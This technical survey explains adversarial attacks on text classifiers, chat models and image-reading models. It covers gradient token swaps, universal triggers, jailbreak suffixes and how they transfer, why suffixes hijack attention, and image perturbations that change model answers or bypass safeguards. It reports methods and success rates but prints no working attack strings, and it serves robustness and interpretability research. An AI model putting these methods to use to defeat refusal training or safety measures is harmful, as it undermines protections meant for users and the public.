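An attacker with white-box access can avoid testing candidates one by one. HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, estimates the effect of replacing a token from the gradient at the current text. If $e_{old}$ and $e_{new}$ are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx(e_{new}-e_{old})\cdot\nabla_{e_{old}}L.$$

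One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position. The attacker can then score every possible token swap with simple multiplication. A 20-token review and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 600,000 swaps.

Take the word "dull" again and suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, with "dull" at $(1,1)$, "slow" at $(1.4,1.4)$ and "tedious" at $(2.6,1)$. Let the gradient at "dull" be $(1,0.5)$. The estimated change is

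$$(0.4,0.4)\cdot(1,0.5)=0.6$$

for "slow" and

$$(1.6,0)\cdot(1,0.5)=1.6$$

for "tedious", so the estimate favours "tedious".

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the new token. Suppose the true loss is

$$L=0.2+d_1+0.5\,d_2-0.5\,d_1^2,$$

where $(d_1,d_2)$ is the displacement from "dull". Its gradient at "dull" is indeed $(1,0.5)$, but the last term makes the loss level off and then fall along the first dimension. The classifier's probability for "negative" is $e^{-L}$.

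| Last word | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | – | – | 82% |
| slow | 0.60 | 0.52 | 49% |
| tedious | 1.60 | 0.32 | 59% |

The linear estimate picks "tedious", which does not change the label, over "slow", which would have. PGD's small steps limit this error on images, but a token swap covers the whole distance between two embeddings at once.

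HotFlip combines several swaps with a beam search, which keeps the few best partly altered texts and extends each by one more swap. Keeping ten texts and making three swaps takes about 30 forward and backward passes. Computing the exact loss of every swap instead would take 18 million passes for the 20-token review.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method mainly to change single characters. When they applied it to the words of film reviews, they required each replacement to have a similar embedding to the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words. One or two swaps fooled a CNN on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. TextFooler, which had no access to gradients, later reduced the accuracy of a CNN of the same design from 78.0% to 2.8% on similar sentences. It could change more words (about three per sentence on average) and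 used a different test of similarity. The limits on an attacker's changes can therefore matter more than the attacker's knowledge of the model.

### One phrase for every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to look for a short phrase that works on many texts at once. For a sentiment classifier, the attacker puts the phrase $t$ in front of $n$ negative reviews and minimises the average loss for the label "positive", $y^*$:

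$$\min_t\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(t\oplus x_i),\,y^*\big),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts. The search replaces the tokens of $t$ repeatedly until the phrase works. The attacker can then add it to a new review without any further computation. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), a survey, triggers computed with white-box access to one model can also work on others.

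A trigger leaves every word of the review in place, so a reader can still see that the review is negative. But the trigger phrase is often conspicuous. Longer triggers tend to be nonsense, which *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes to the search updating each token separately. A later method by Song and colleagues generates the tokens jointly to make the phrase more natural.

Greedy coordinate search, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a check on the linear estimate. Applied to the sentiment classifier, it would append a fixed number of tokens to a review and repeat these steps:

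1. Use the gradient to list promising replacements at each appended position.
2. Make a batch of candidate strings, each with one of these replacements.
3. Run the classifier on every candidate and keep the string with the lowest true loss for "positive".

In the two-dimensional example, such a search would test both "slow" and "tedious" and choose "slow". The gradient only has to put a good token somewhere on the list. However, each step requires running the model many times, and the search can still get stuck when no single replacement improves the string but replacing two tokens at once would.

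### Optimising a distribution over tokens

Guo and colleagues took a different approach in 2021. They avoided choosing tokens during the search by optimising a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. If $\pi_v$ is the probability of token $v$, the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings,

$$\bar e=\sum_v\pi_v e_v,\qquad \pi=\mathrm{softmax}(\theta).$$

The numbers in $\theta$ are continuous, so gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels and can change all positions together. This technique is called continuous relaxation. The attacker can also add penalties to the same loss for unlikely wording or changed meaning.

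The attacker must still end with real tokens, and a mixture of tokens can fool a model even when none of them does so alone. In the example above, a mixture of 62.5% "tedious" and 37.5% "dull" has the embedding $(2,1)$. The loss is 0.70 and the probability of "negative" is 49.7%, so the classifier calls the review positive, although it would call the review negative with either word alone.

A common remedy is to add random noise to $\theta$ and divide the sum by a low temperature before the softmax. Each sample then puts nearly all its weight on one token, so the model receives inputs close to real text during the optimisation. Afterwards, the attacker draws several sentences from the distribution and tests them on the model.

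### Does the meaning survive?

The success rate of a text attack is valid only if the altered sentences keep their correct labels. Jin and colleagues checked this by attacking 100 MR sentences with TextFooler and asking two native speakers to label a mixture of the original and altered versions. The labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. The judges also rated similarity of meaning at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the grammar of the altered sentences at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals.

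Some of the 8% disagreement may be ordinary human inconsistency. Even if all of it came from invalid attacks, the attacked LSTM's accuracy would still have fallen to about 9%, instead of 3.1%. The check is weaker evidence about the attacks on BERT, because the judges saw sentences made to fool the LSTM, and TextFooler had to change more words to fool BERT.

Li and colleagues had three people label 100 original and 100 altered IMDB reviews. Human accuracy was 91% on the originals and 85% on the altered ones, while BERT's fell from 90.9% to 11.4%. Changes in the reviews' meaning can explain only a small part of BERT's drop.

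The result was worse on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Human accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. A small change in wording can reverse the right answer in this task. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not.

A word substitution can preserve a text's correct label without preserving its meaning. In one IMDB review, BERT-Attack changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", and the classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative. Most readers would still call the review positive, but few would call the two phrases equivalent. Some of TextFooler's substitutions were also ungrammatical, such as "testify the ransom money" for "shows the ransom money".

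Automatic similarity scores cannot fully replace human readers. Jin and colleagues found that the Universal Sentence Encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences shorter than about 20 tokens, and sentences in the MR dataset average 20 words.

### Results from 2025

Newer text classifiers are more accurate than BERT on ordinary reviews but little better under attack. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) tested several on all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, another set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are successors to BERT, and BGE-M3 is a larger model designed to produce embeddings of whole texts. The TextBugger attack both misspells and replaces words.

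| Model | Without attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| RoBERTa | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% |
| DeBERTa | 95.2% | 8.6% | 39.7% |
| BGE-M3 | 93.4% | 6.6% | 38.0% |

TextFooler used an average of 91 queries per sentence against BGE-M3, and TextBugger used 43. BGE-M3 has about five times as many parameters as BERT, but both models had the same accuracy under TextFooler's attack. The task mattered more than the model. On multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, TextFooler reduced RoBERTa's accuracy only from 71.2% to 58.0%.

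Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) reported a much more favourable result for RoBERTa in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, where BERT-Attack never succeeded against it. But they made only seven attempts, so the true success rate could be as high as 35%. They also reported that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 48% to 3%, but 48% is about what guessing between two labels would achieve, so their BERT had not learned the task.

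Large language models can also classify reviews when prompted, but they may return only a label, with no score to guide an attacker. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a surrogate model. They used the target model to label 50 texts, grouped the texts and labels into three broad clusters, and trained a small transformer, the surrogate, to predict the cluster. They then replaced words with synonyms to push each review towards the cluster furthest from it in meaning, and submitted the altered review to the target.

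On SST5, which grades film reviews from very negative to very positive, one attempt per review changed the label 32.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.8% for GPT-4.1. With five attempts, the rates were 56.1% and 80.7%. An attack that queried the target model repeatedly reached 55.6% on GPT-4o with about 12 queries per review and 66.8% on GPT-4.1 with about 16.

These success rates are not comparable with those on two-label tasks, because any change of label counts as a success, even one from "negative" to "very negative". Wang, Liang and colleagues measured similarity automatically, without human judges. The difference in scoring may also explain why their attack seems to transfer so well. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDB reviews that had fooled an LSTM, BERT still classified 87.9% of them correctly.

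### How the text is cut into tokens

A classifier's answer can also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. BERT's tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. When it splits a word into several tokens instead of one, the model starts from different vectors and all later tokens shift position. A reader sees the same or nearly the same word, but the classifier may have seen few training examples split that way. A misspelling can cause such a split, since the altered word is usually missing from the vocabulary.

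In models that read individual characters, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing one letter could move a word's internal vector close to that of an unrelated word. After "local" became "loral", for example, the word with the nearest vector was "moral".

Words that BERT splits into pieces also give an attacker more options. For a word of three pieces, with ten candidates for each piece, BERT-Attack has 1,000 combinations to rank. When Li and colleagues made the attack skip such words, BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews under attack rose only from 5.1% to 7.1%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the same text differently.

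### Strings that weaken refusals

Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests. Greedy coordinate search can find strings, called adversarial suffixes, that make such a model less likely to refuse. It does this by minimising a loss that measures how unlikely a chosen reply is. Attackers often compute these suffixes on an open model and try them on another.

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) measured this kind of transfer with 100 harmful requests and five models. GPT-4 judged whether each attack succeeded. The five open models date from 2023 and 2024 and have about seven billion parameters each, so the results are a poor guide to the much larger commercial models now in use. The ranges in the table cover strings optimised to go before or after the request. An attack counts as successful if the string works in either place.

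| Target model | String computed on the target | String computed on another model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 12–15% | 12–28% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 46–61% | 0–5% |
| Mistral | 80–94% | 31–59% |
| Llama 2 | 36–41% | 0–1% |
| Vicuna | 97–99% | 52–73% |

Whether a string transferred depended mainly on the target model. Strings computed on each of the other models worked on Vicuna more than half the time, while almost none worked on Llama 2 or Qwen 2.5, though both were vulnerable to strings computed on them directly.

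Much of the highest transfer rate comes from counting an attack as successful if the string works in either of two positions. Strings optimised on Llama 2 for placement after the request succeeded against Vicuna 73% of the time by this measure, but only 24% of the time when placed after the request.

A low white-box success rate can understate a model's vulnerability. Strings computed on DeepSeek LLM itself fooled it 12% to 15% of the time, while strings computed on Qwen 2.5 fooled it 27% to 28% of the time. The direct search must therefore have missed strings that work.

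## What do adversarial suffixes do inside a language model?

The search that finds adversarial suffixes checks only whether a string makes the wanted reply more likely, not how the string works, and many of the suffixes look like gibberish. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how suffixes work on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and repeated the most important checks on versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

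Some of the suffixes worked on far more instructions than others, including many not used in the search. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this property universality, and they wanted to know what the more universal suffixes do differently.

Software places the user's text, including any adversarial suffix, inside a fixed template before a chat model processes it. The template's last few tokens come after the suffix and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last template position, so the suffix can influence that first token only by changing the vectors computed at the template tokens. Later reply tokens can also attend to the suffix directly, but the tokens of the request cannot, because they come before it.

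### Blocking and copying signals

An experimenter can use attention knockout to find which path an attack depends on, blocking one path at a time and checking whether the attack still works. To block the path from the suffix to the template, the experimenter sets the attention logit $b_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every template token $i$ and suffix token $j$. The softmax then gives the suffix a weight of zero and divides its share among the other tokens.

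Suppose a template token gives 50% of its attention to the request, 30% to the suffix and 20% to everything else. Knocking out its attention to the suffix raises the other two shares to 71% and 29%. The experimenter has to block this path in several layers, since the same information could otherwise get through in the next layer. All other paths stay open, including the one from the suffix to the later reply tokens.

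Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), a study of another kind of jailbreak, uses "clean run" for the run in which the model refuses and "corrupted run" for the run in which the attack succeeds. In the patched run, one component, such as an attention head, takes its value from the other run while the rest of the input stays the same.

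Researchers can copy values in either direction. If a value from the successful attack makes a refusing model comply, that value is enough to cause compliance in that setting. If a value from the refusing run makes a jailbroken model refuse, the attack depended on changing that value. Suppose the probability of refusal is 90% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run. If patching one head from the clean run into the corrupted run raises it to 70%, the patch has recovered 60 of the 80 points, or three quarters of the difference.

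Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the attack mainly to the path from the suffix to the last template tokens before generation. This is stronger evidence than attention weights alone, because the experimenter changes the path and observes the effect on the reply. However, knockout can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. A patched value comes from a real run, although the combination of values may still be unnatural.

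### The dominance score

The dominance score measures how much the suffix, or any other group of tokens, adds to the output of attention at those template tokens. Attention weights alone can't show this, because a token with a high weight may have a short value vector and add little to the output.

For a template token $i$, the output of one attention layer is

$$y_i=\sum_h\sum_j a_{ij}^{h}\,v_j^{h}W_O^{h},$$

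where the attention weights $a_{ij}^{h}$ and values $v_j^{h}$ belong to head $h$, and $W_O^{h}$ is the matrix that turns that head's output back into a full token vector. The contribution of a group of tokens $S$, such as the suffix, is the part of this sum that comes from the group:

$$c_{S\to i}=\sum_h\sum_{j\in S}a_{ij}^{h}\,v_j^{h}W_O^{h}.$$

In its simplest form, the score is the dot product of this contribution with the whole output:

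$$D_{S\to i}=c_{S\to i}\cdot y_i.$$

A group's score is large when its contribution is long and points the same way as the total, and negative when it opposes the total. If the groups cover all the tokens, their scores add up to the squared length of $y_i$, so dividing by that length squared gives each group's share.

This example uses the attention weights from the knockout example, with one head and two-dimensional vectors. The values in the second column already include the matrix $W_O$.

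| Group | Value | Attention weight | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Suffix | (2, 8) | 0.3 | (0.6, 2.4) | 6 |
| Everything else | (2, −2) | 0.2 | (0.4, −0.4) | 0 |

The contributions add up to $(2,2)$. The suffix's score is $0.6\times2+2.4\times2=6$, out of a total of 8. The suffix therefore accounts for 75% of the output, although it receives 30% of the attention, less than the request does.

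Ben-Tov and colleagues found in their experiments that optimised suffixes had an unusually strong influence on what the model computed at the last template tokens, an effect they call hijacking. Optimised suffixes with a stronger influence also tended to work on more instructions.

That relationship is a correlation, and some other property of a suffix could produce both high dominance and wide generalisation. But Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to improve the search for suffixes, which in some cases made the suffixes up to five times as universal with no extra computation. This supports a causal link between hijacking and universality, although changing the search may also have altered other properties of the suffixes.

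The result resembles attention capture in vision transformers, where one adversarial patch can supply most of the information that other tokens receive through attention. A suffix has a narrower target because it mainly needs to control the few positions from which the reply starts.

### Suppressing the influence

If the attack depends on this path, weakening the path should protect the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by suppressing the hijacking while the model generates its reply. This reduced the attack's success by at least half, and they report minimal loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks.

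The example above shows why suppression can work without removing any words from the prompt. Multiplying the suffix's contribution by 0.1 changes the total output from $(2,2)$ to $(1.46,-0.16)$. The suffix's share falls from 75% to about 2%, and the request's rises from 25% to 68%. Later layers then work mostly from the request, which gives the model's safety training a better chance to take effect.

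In deployment, nothing marks which of the user's tokens belong to a suffix, so a defence has to weaken strong influences from the user's message in general. This could make the model less useful, because some instructions in ordinary messages should have a strong influence, such as a request for an answer in French. Results on general benchmarks may miss harm to prompts that depend heavily on a few words.

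Halving the success rate also leaves many attacks working. A suffix that succeeded on 60% of instructions could succeed on 30% after the mitigation. An attacker who knows about the suppression could look for strings that affect the reply through a different path in the model.

### When the optimised tokens come first

In February 2026, Eddoubi and colleagues tested the explanation by placing the optimised tokens before the request as well as after it. The table gives white-box attack success rates for strings left in the position the search had optimised them for.

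| Model | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 91% |

Neither position was better on all five models. An account of these attacks that applies only to suffixes would therefore leave out much of the problem.

Eddoubi and colleagues then measured how much attention the reply gave to the optimised tokens and to the original request. For a group of input tokens $S$, reply tokens $O$ and the attention weights $W_l$ of layer $l$, their score is

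$$s_S=\frac{1}{|S|\,|O|}\sum_{j\in S}\sum_{i\in O}W_{l,i,j}.$$

With suffixes, the later layers gave more attention to the optimised tokens, as expected under the hijacking account. With prefixes, attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request, even though the measured attacks had succeeded. The early layers gave more attention to the prefix, but this did not fully explain the attack on every model.

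These results show that an attack can succeed without high attention to the optimised tokens in the later layers. They do not refute the finding about suffixes, partly because the two studies measured attention from different places. Eddoubi and colleagues measured it from the tokens of the reply, while the hijacking study measured it from the template tokens just before the reply.

The dominance score is also an average per token. Suppose a 20-token string receives 30% of the attention and a 10-token request receives 20%. Ignoring the value vectors, which the dominance score includes, the string averages 1.5% per token and the request 2%. The request therefore appears to dominate even though the string receives more attention in total.

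Unlike a suffix, a prefix comes before the request, so the request's tokens can also attend to it, and the model may compute different vectors for the harmful words from the start. Later layers could then attend mostly to the request, even though the prefix has already altered its representation. The extra attention to prefixes in early layers fits this idea, but Eddoubi and colleagues did not intervene on the model to test it. A direct test would be to block attention from the request's tokens to the prefix. If the attack then failed, the prefix must have worked by changing how the model represents the request.

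### What attention weights can explain

Researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions long before they studied jailbreaks. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two positions. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that they could replace the weights with others and leave predictions almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that many of these replacement weights were unrealistic. When they allowed only weights that a model might plausibly have learned, they found that attention did carry some explanatory information.

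Sorokoletova and colleagues looked for such information in another kind of attack, which rewrites harmful requests as poems. On Qwen3-14B, poems succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the corresponding prose requests. They summarised the attention from the first 50 reply tokens in 72 numbers per prompt and trained simple classifiers on those numbers. The classifiers could tell poems from prose almost perfectly. Within each format, they were much less reliable at predicting whether the reply would be harmful, though still better than chance.

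The attention patterns therefore reflected the prompt's style clearly and the outcome much more weakly. The summary of these patterns may have lost some of the signal, because it combined layers 7 to 39 into one group and kept only the strongest head at each position. Averaging over so many layers could hide an effect confined to a few of them.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) offers similar evidence about attacks that surround a harmful request with other text. The model consistently shifted attention to the added text, but it did so as much when it refused as when it complied, so this shift cannot explain why one attack works and another fails.

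*Attention Slipping* (2025) found that attention to the harmful request falls when optimised suffixes succeed. It followed 60-token suffixes through 2,000 steps of the search on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, and attention to the request fell in all four as the search proceeded. On Gemma2-9B, the median of the paper's attention measure fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. This is consistent with the hijacking account, but the fall could be a cause of the model's compliance or a side effect of the search.

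### Stronger tests by intervention

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports experiments that varied the influence of attention sinks, a suspected cause of successful attacks. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens. The first token of a prompt, punctuation and template tokens often act as sinks, and the study found that suffix tokens tend to create new ones. Amplifying the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut attack success by up to 84%, which would reduce a success rate of 50% to 8%.

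Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal vectors largely controls whether it refuses. Moving a vector along this direction makes refusal more or less likely, depending on which way it moves. According to *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, the suffix's sink tokens add changes along this direction that build up from layer to layer and suppress refusal. The suffix would then have to both gain influence over later tokens and push them away from refusal. High attention with the wrong value vector would give it influence without suppressing refusal.

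Other interventions show that a plausible cause can easily fail such a test. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examined the last template token before the reply, the same region that the hijacking study identified. It used feature vectors, which are directions in the model's internal state representing named concepts. Across models, adding a suffix shifted the state towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. But the study selected the features that changed most, and a large change does not prove that a feature caused the reply.

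*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested whether other features play this kind of causal role. For each of four successful attacks, it set the three features that the attack had activated most strongly to zero. The model still produced harmful content in all four cases. With only four attempts, it remains possible that this intervention restores refusal up to about 50% of the time, but the result is a reason not to assume that the most active features cause an attack to succeed.

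The size of an intervention also matters. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, halving or doubling an attention head's output, or shifting its attention logits, had weak and inconsistent effects. Setting the outputs of carefully chosen heads to zero reduced compliance with harmful requests much more and mostly preserved ordinary behaviour. These tests used surrounding text instead of optimised suffixes, so they do not contradict the success of partial suppression in the hijacking study. They do suggest that a component can be important even if weakening it has little effect.

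*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the smallest set of changes, or patches, that would restore refusal. It used 225 pairs of prompts for a Llama model and 438 for Gemma-3. In each pair, the model refused the original request but complied with a jailbroken version. On Llama, an average of six to eight patches in the early layers was enough. Gemma-3 needed about nine, which worked only from layer 36 onwards. The method by Arditi and colleagues instead changed the middle layers at every token of the prompt, often 50 to 200 positions.

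The small number of patches supports the idea that a jailbreak depends on a few local changes. The difference between the two models is evidence against any single account of where those changes happen. Developers who build a defence around particular layers in one model may need to search again for the right layers in another.

### From small models to larger ones

The main evidence for hijacking comes from a model with about two billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. A larger model has more layers and attention heads, so a suffix may have more paths to affect the reply, or the model may have more ways to recover the refusal after the template tokens. Its safety training may also be more extensive.

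*Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, a catalogue entry by the security company Promptfoo, lists Qwen2.5-32B among the models in the hijacking study. It gives no separate result for that model, so it doesn't show whether the effect is as strong there as in Gemma2-2B.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares sizes more directly, though for jailbreaks that use a template of misleading text. It divided the attention heads of Llama-3-70B into two groups by their response to attack. The template's tokens strongly suppressed the first group, with a median contribution of about −4, while the second kept a positive contribution of about 2. The harmful words contributed about the same to both groups. Models with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern.

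This agrees with one part of the account of suffixes: an attack can override the model's response to a harmful request without erasing the information that the request is harmful. It does not replicate the rest, because these numbers divide up each head's contribution without blocking any path and do not measure how an optimised suffix influences the final template tokens.

The closest support for the hijacking study therefore comes from the work on attention sinks, which changed the influence of suffix tokens across several models and suffix attacks. Neither that work nor the observations on models with seven to nine billion parameters repeats the original experiment, which compared dominance and universality. Outside researchers cannot run such a test on a commercial model whose internal activations are secret. They can test whether a suffix transfers to the model, but a failed transfer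 would not rule out the mechanism, since a different suffix might still hijack it.

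## What changes when a language model also reads images?

An attacker who can only enter text has to search through discrete tokens to find an adversarial suffix. If the model also accepts images, the attacker can change pixels instead, and PGD works again.

### From pixels to an answer

Most open models that read images have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called the projection converts these to the format of the language model's token embeddings, and the language model attends to them along with the text tokens. The image encoder often comes from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. SigLIP has a similar design. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna.

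Write $f_V$ for the encoder, $f_A$ for the projection, $x$ for the image and $t$ for the text tokens. The probability of a reply $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x,t)=\prod_i p\big(y_i\mid y_{<i},\,f_A(f_V(x)),\,t\big).$$

Every step from the pixels to the model's output probabilities is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the reply. The language model accepts whatever vectors the projection produces, so image vectors, unlike text embeddings, don't have to match any token. The attacker still can't choose these vectors freely, since some permitted image has to produce them.

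NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives a simple example. PaliGemma 2, which joins SigLIP to the language model Gemma 2, receives a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" It answers "stop". The attacker can't change the question but has white-box access and control of the picture, and uses PGD to minimise

$$L=u_{\text{stop}}-u_{\text{go}},$$

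where $u$ is the model's output score for a token before the softmax. After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, which made it 3.7 times as likely as "go". After eight steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 by 13.7 to 5.6, or about 3,400 to 1. Most of the change between steps 4 and 20 came from lowering the score of "stop".

The same method also made PaliGemma 2 answer "eject", which an image classifier with only the classes "stop" and "go" could not have done. A language model can output any token in its vocabulary, so software that acts on its answer may have no rule for it.

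NVIDIA also tried an adversarial patch, which could be a sticker near the traffic light or a banner advertisement on a screen that an AI agent reads. As in the tests by Gu and colleagues, the patch worked only when it was placed with almost pixel-perfect accuracy.

### Early evidence that images were easier to attack

In 2023, image attacks looked far more effective than text attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried to make chat models output toxic words. On Vicuna, the better of two text attacks succeeded 6% of the time with 30 adversarial tokens before the question and 8% with them after it. The other, the continuous relaxation by Guo and colleagues, succeeded at most 1% of the time. Image attacks succeeded every time on all the multimodal models tested, including LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, which are both built on Vicuna.

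The comparison was uneven because the image attack started from random noise and had no effective limit on how much it could change the image. However, it needed only small changes to succeed, and the smallest were for LLaVA.

The text attacks were also weak. Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build test cases on GPT-2, an older language model, for which they knew a successful input existed. The better text attack solved only 11% of them, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would work. Greedy coordinate search later succeeded on Vicuna nearly every time, so much of the original gap between text and image attacks came from the search method.

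Later work confirms that attackers can still use images to get around a model's safety training. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes a study in which altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. The tests used BLIP-2, an older research model, so they are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

### Damaging the encoder or choosing the answer

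The traffic-light attack alters the image to make the whole model give one chosen answer. It needs the language model's gradients, and the resulting image may not work with a different question. An attacker can instead target the encoder alone, altering the image so that its vectors move away from those of a red light. The attacker then has no control over the reply, and the model might still answer "stop", but the same image can cause errors in every task that uses the encoder.

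Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, explain why the damage reaches the language model. If the projection is a matrix $W$ and the attack changes the encoder's output by $\Delta z$, the change $\Delta m$ in the projected vectors satisfies

$$\lVert\Delta m\rVert\ge\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$. As long as this is above zero, the projection can't cancel the change. The bound does not guarantee a wrong answer, since the language model could ignore the difference.

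LLaVA uses the image encoder's patch tokens but not its class token, so Mei and colleagues alter images to minimise the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch tokens. They report that this attack, with perturbation budgets of at most 4/255, reduced captioning scores by 94.5% and question-answering scores by 75.7%. Images optimised through the whole model for one of these tasks had little effect on the other.

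Models that share an encoder also share some of its weaknesses. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, computed adversarial images on OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model. These images reduced LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures how closely its captions match captions written by people, from 115.5 to 25.5.

### Attacking the encoder's attention

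Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attack the encoder in two ways at once. One part of their loss moves the image's embedding away from its original value. The other redirects attention in the last layer by minimising

$$L_{attn}=\sum_h\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}a^{h}_{ij}\,\tilde a^{h}_{ij},$$

where $a$ and $\tilde a$ are the attention weights for the clean and altered images, $h$ is the head and $N$ is the number of tokens. The sums over $i$ and $j$ leave out the class token.

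Suppose a query gives three tokens attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the altered image leaves these weights unchanged, they contribute $0.49+0.04+0.01=0.54$ to the inner sum. Swapping the first and last weights reduces the contribution to 0.18. The loss therefore rewards moving attention to tokens that had received little of it, whereas Attention-Fool draws attention to one chosen token.

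The attack needs no labels or captions. The table compares the two losses on different tasks, with CIDEr multiplied by 100 to put it on the same scale as the other scores in this section.

| Task and measure | Budget | No attack | Embedding loss | Attention loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, attack success | 2/255 | – | 97.9% | 86.4% | 98.4% |
| Retrieving a picture's caption, attack success | 2/255 | – | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
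| Captioning, CIDEr | 8/255 | 129.1 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Segmentation, overlap with true regions | 8/255 | 0.420 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Depth estimation, error | 8/255 | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

The first row uses a ViT-B/16, the second CLIP and the third BLIP-2. The last two rows use DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images.

Silva and colleagues conclude that attacking the embedding works better for tasks that depend on the overall meaning of an image, while attacking attention works better where spatial detail matters. This comparison is harder to interpret because the budgets were four times as large for the last three tasks. In a separate test of CLIP classification at 8/255, the embedding loss was still slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for the attention loss.

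An attack designed for a single task can do more damage than a general one. One made for depth estimation raised the error to 2.60, but for segmentation the general attack did as well as a specialised one.

The perturbations transferred poorly to other encoders. Those computed on CLIP's ViT stopped the correct caption from ranking first only 6.4% of the time on a CLIP model with a CNN encoder, and 2.4% of the time on ALBEF, another image-and-text model. The threat to many tasks at once is therefore greatest when they share an encoder whose weights the attacker has.

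### Transfer to closed models

Attacks designed for transfer do much better, even on current commercial models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, start with a source image and a target image, such as a red light and a green one. They change the source so that several open encoders give it vectors similar to the target's:

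$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_m D_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,f_m(x_{target})\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $D_m$ measures the mismatch on encoder $f_m$, comparing both whole-image vectors and groups of patch tokens. The method matches similar groups and gives less weight to those with no good counterpart. It also varies the brightness and colour balance at each step so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact version of the image.

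Jia and colleagues tested the attack in August 2026 on 1,000 image pairs, using five surrogate models and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table compares its success rate with that of the better of two earlier attacks.

| Closed model | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

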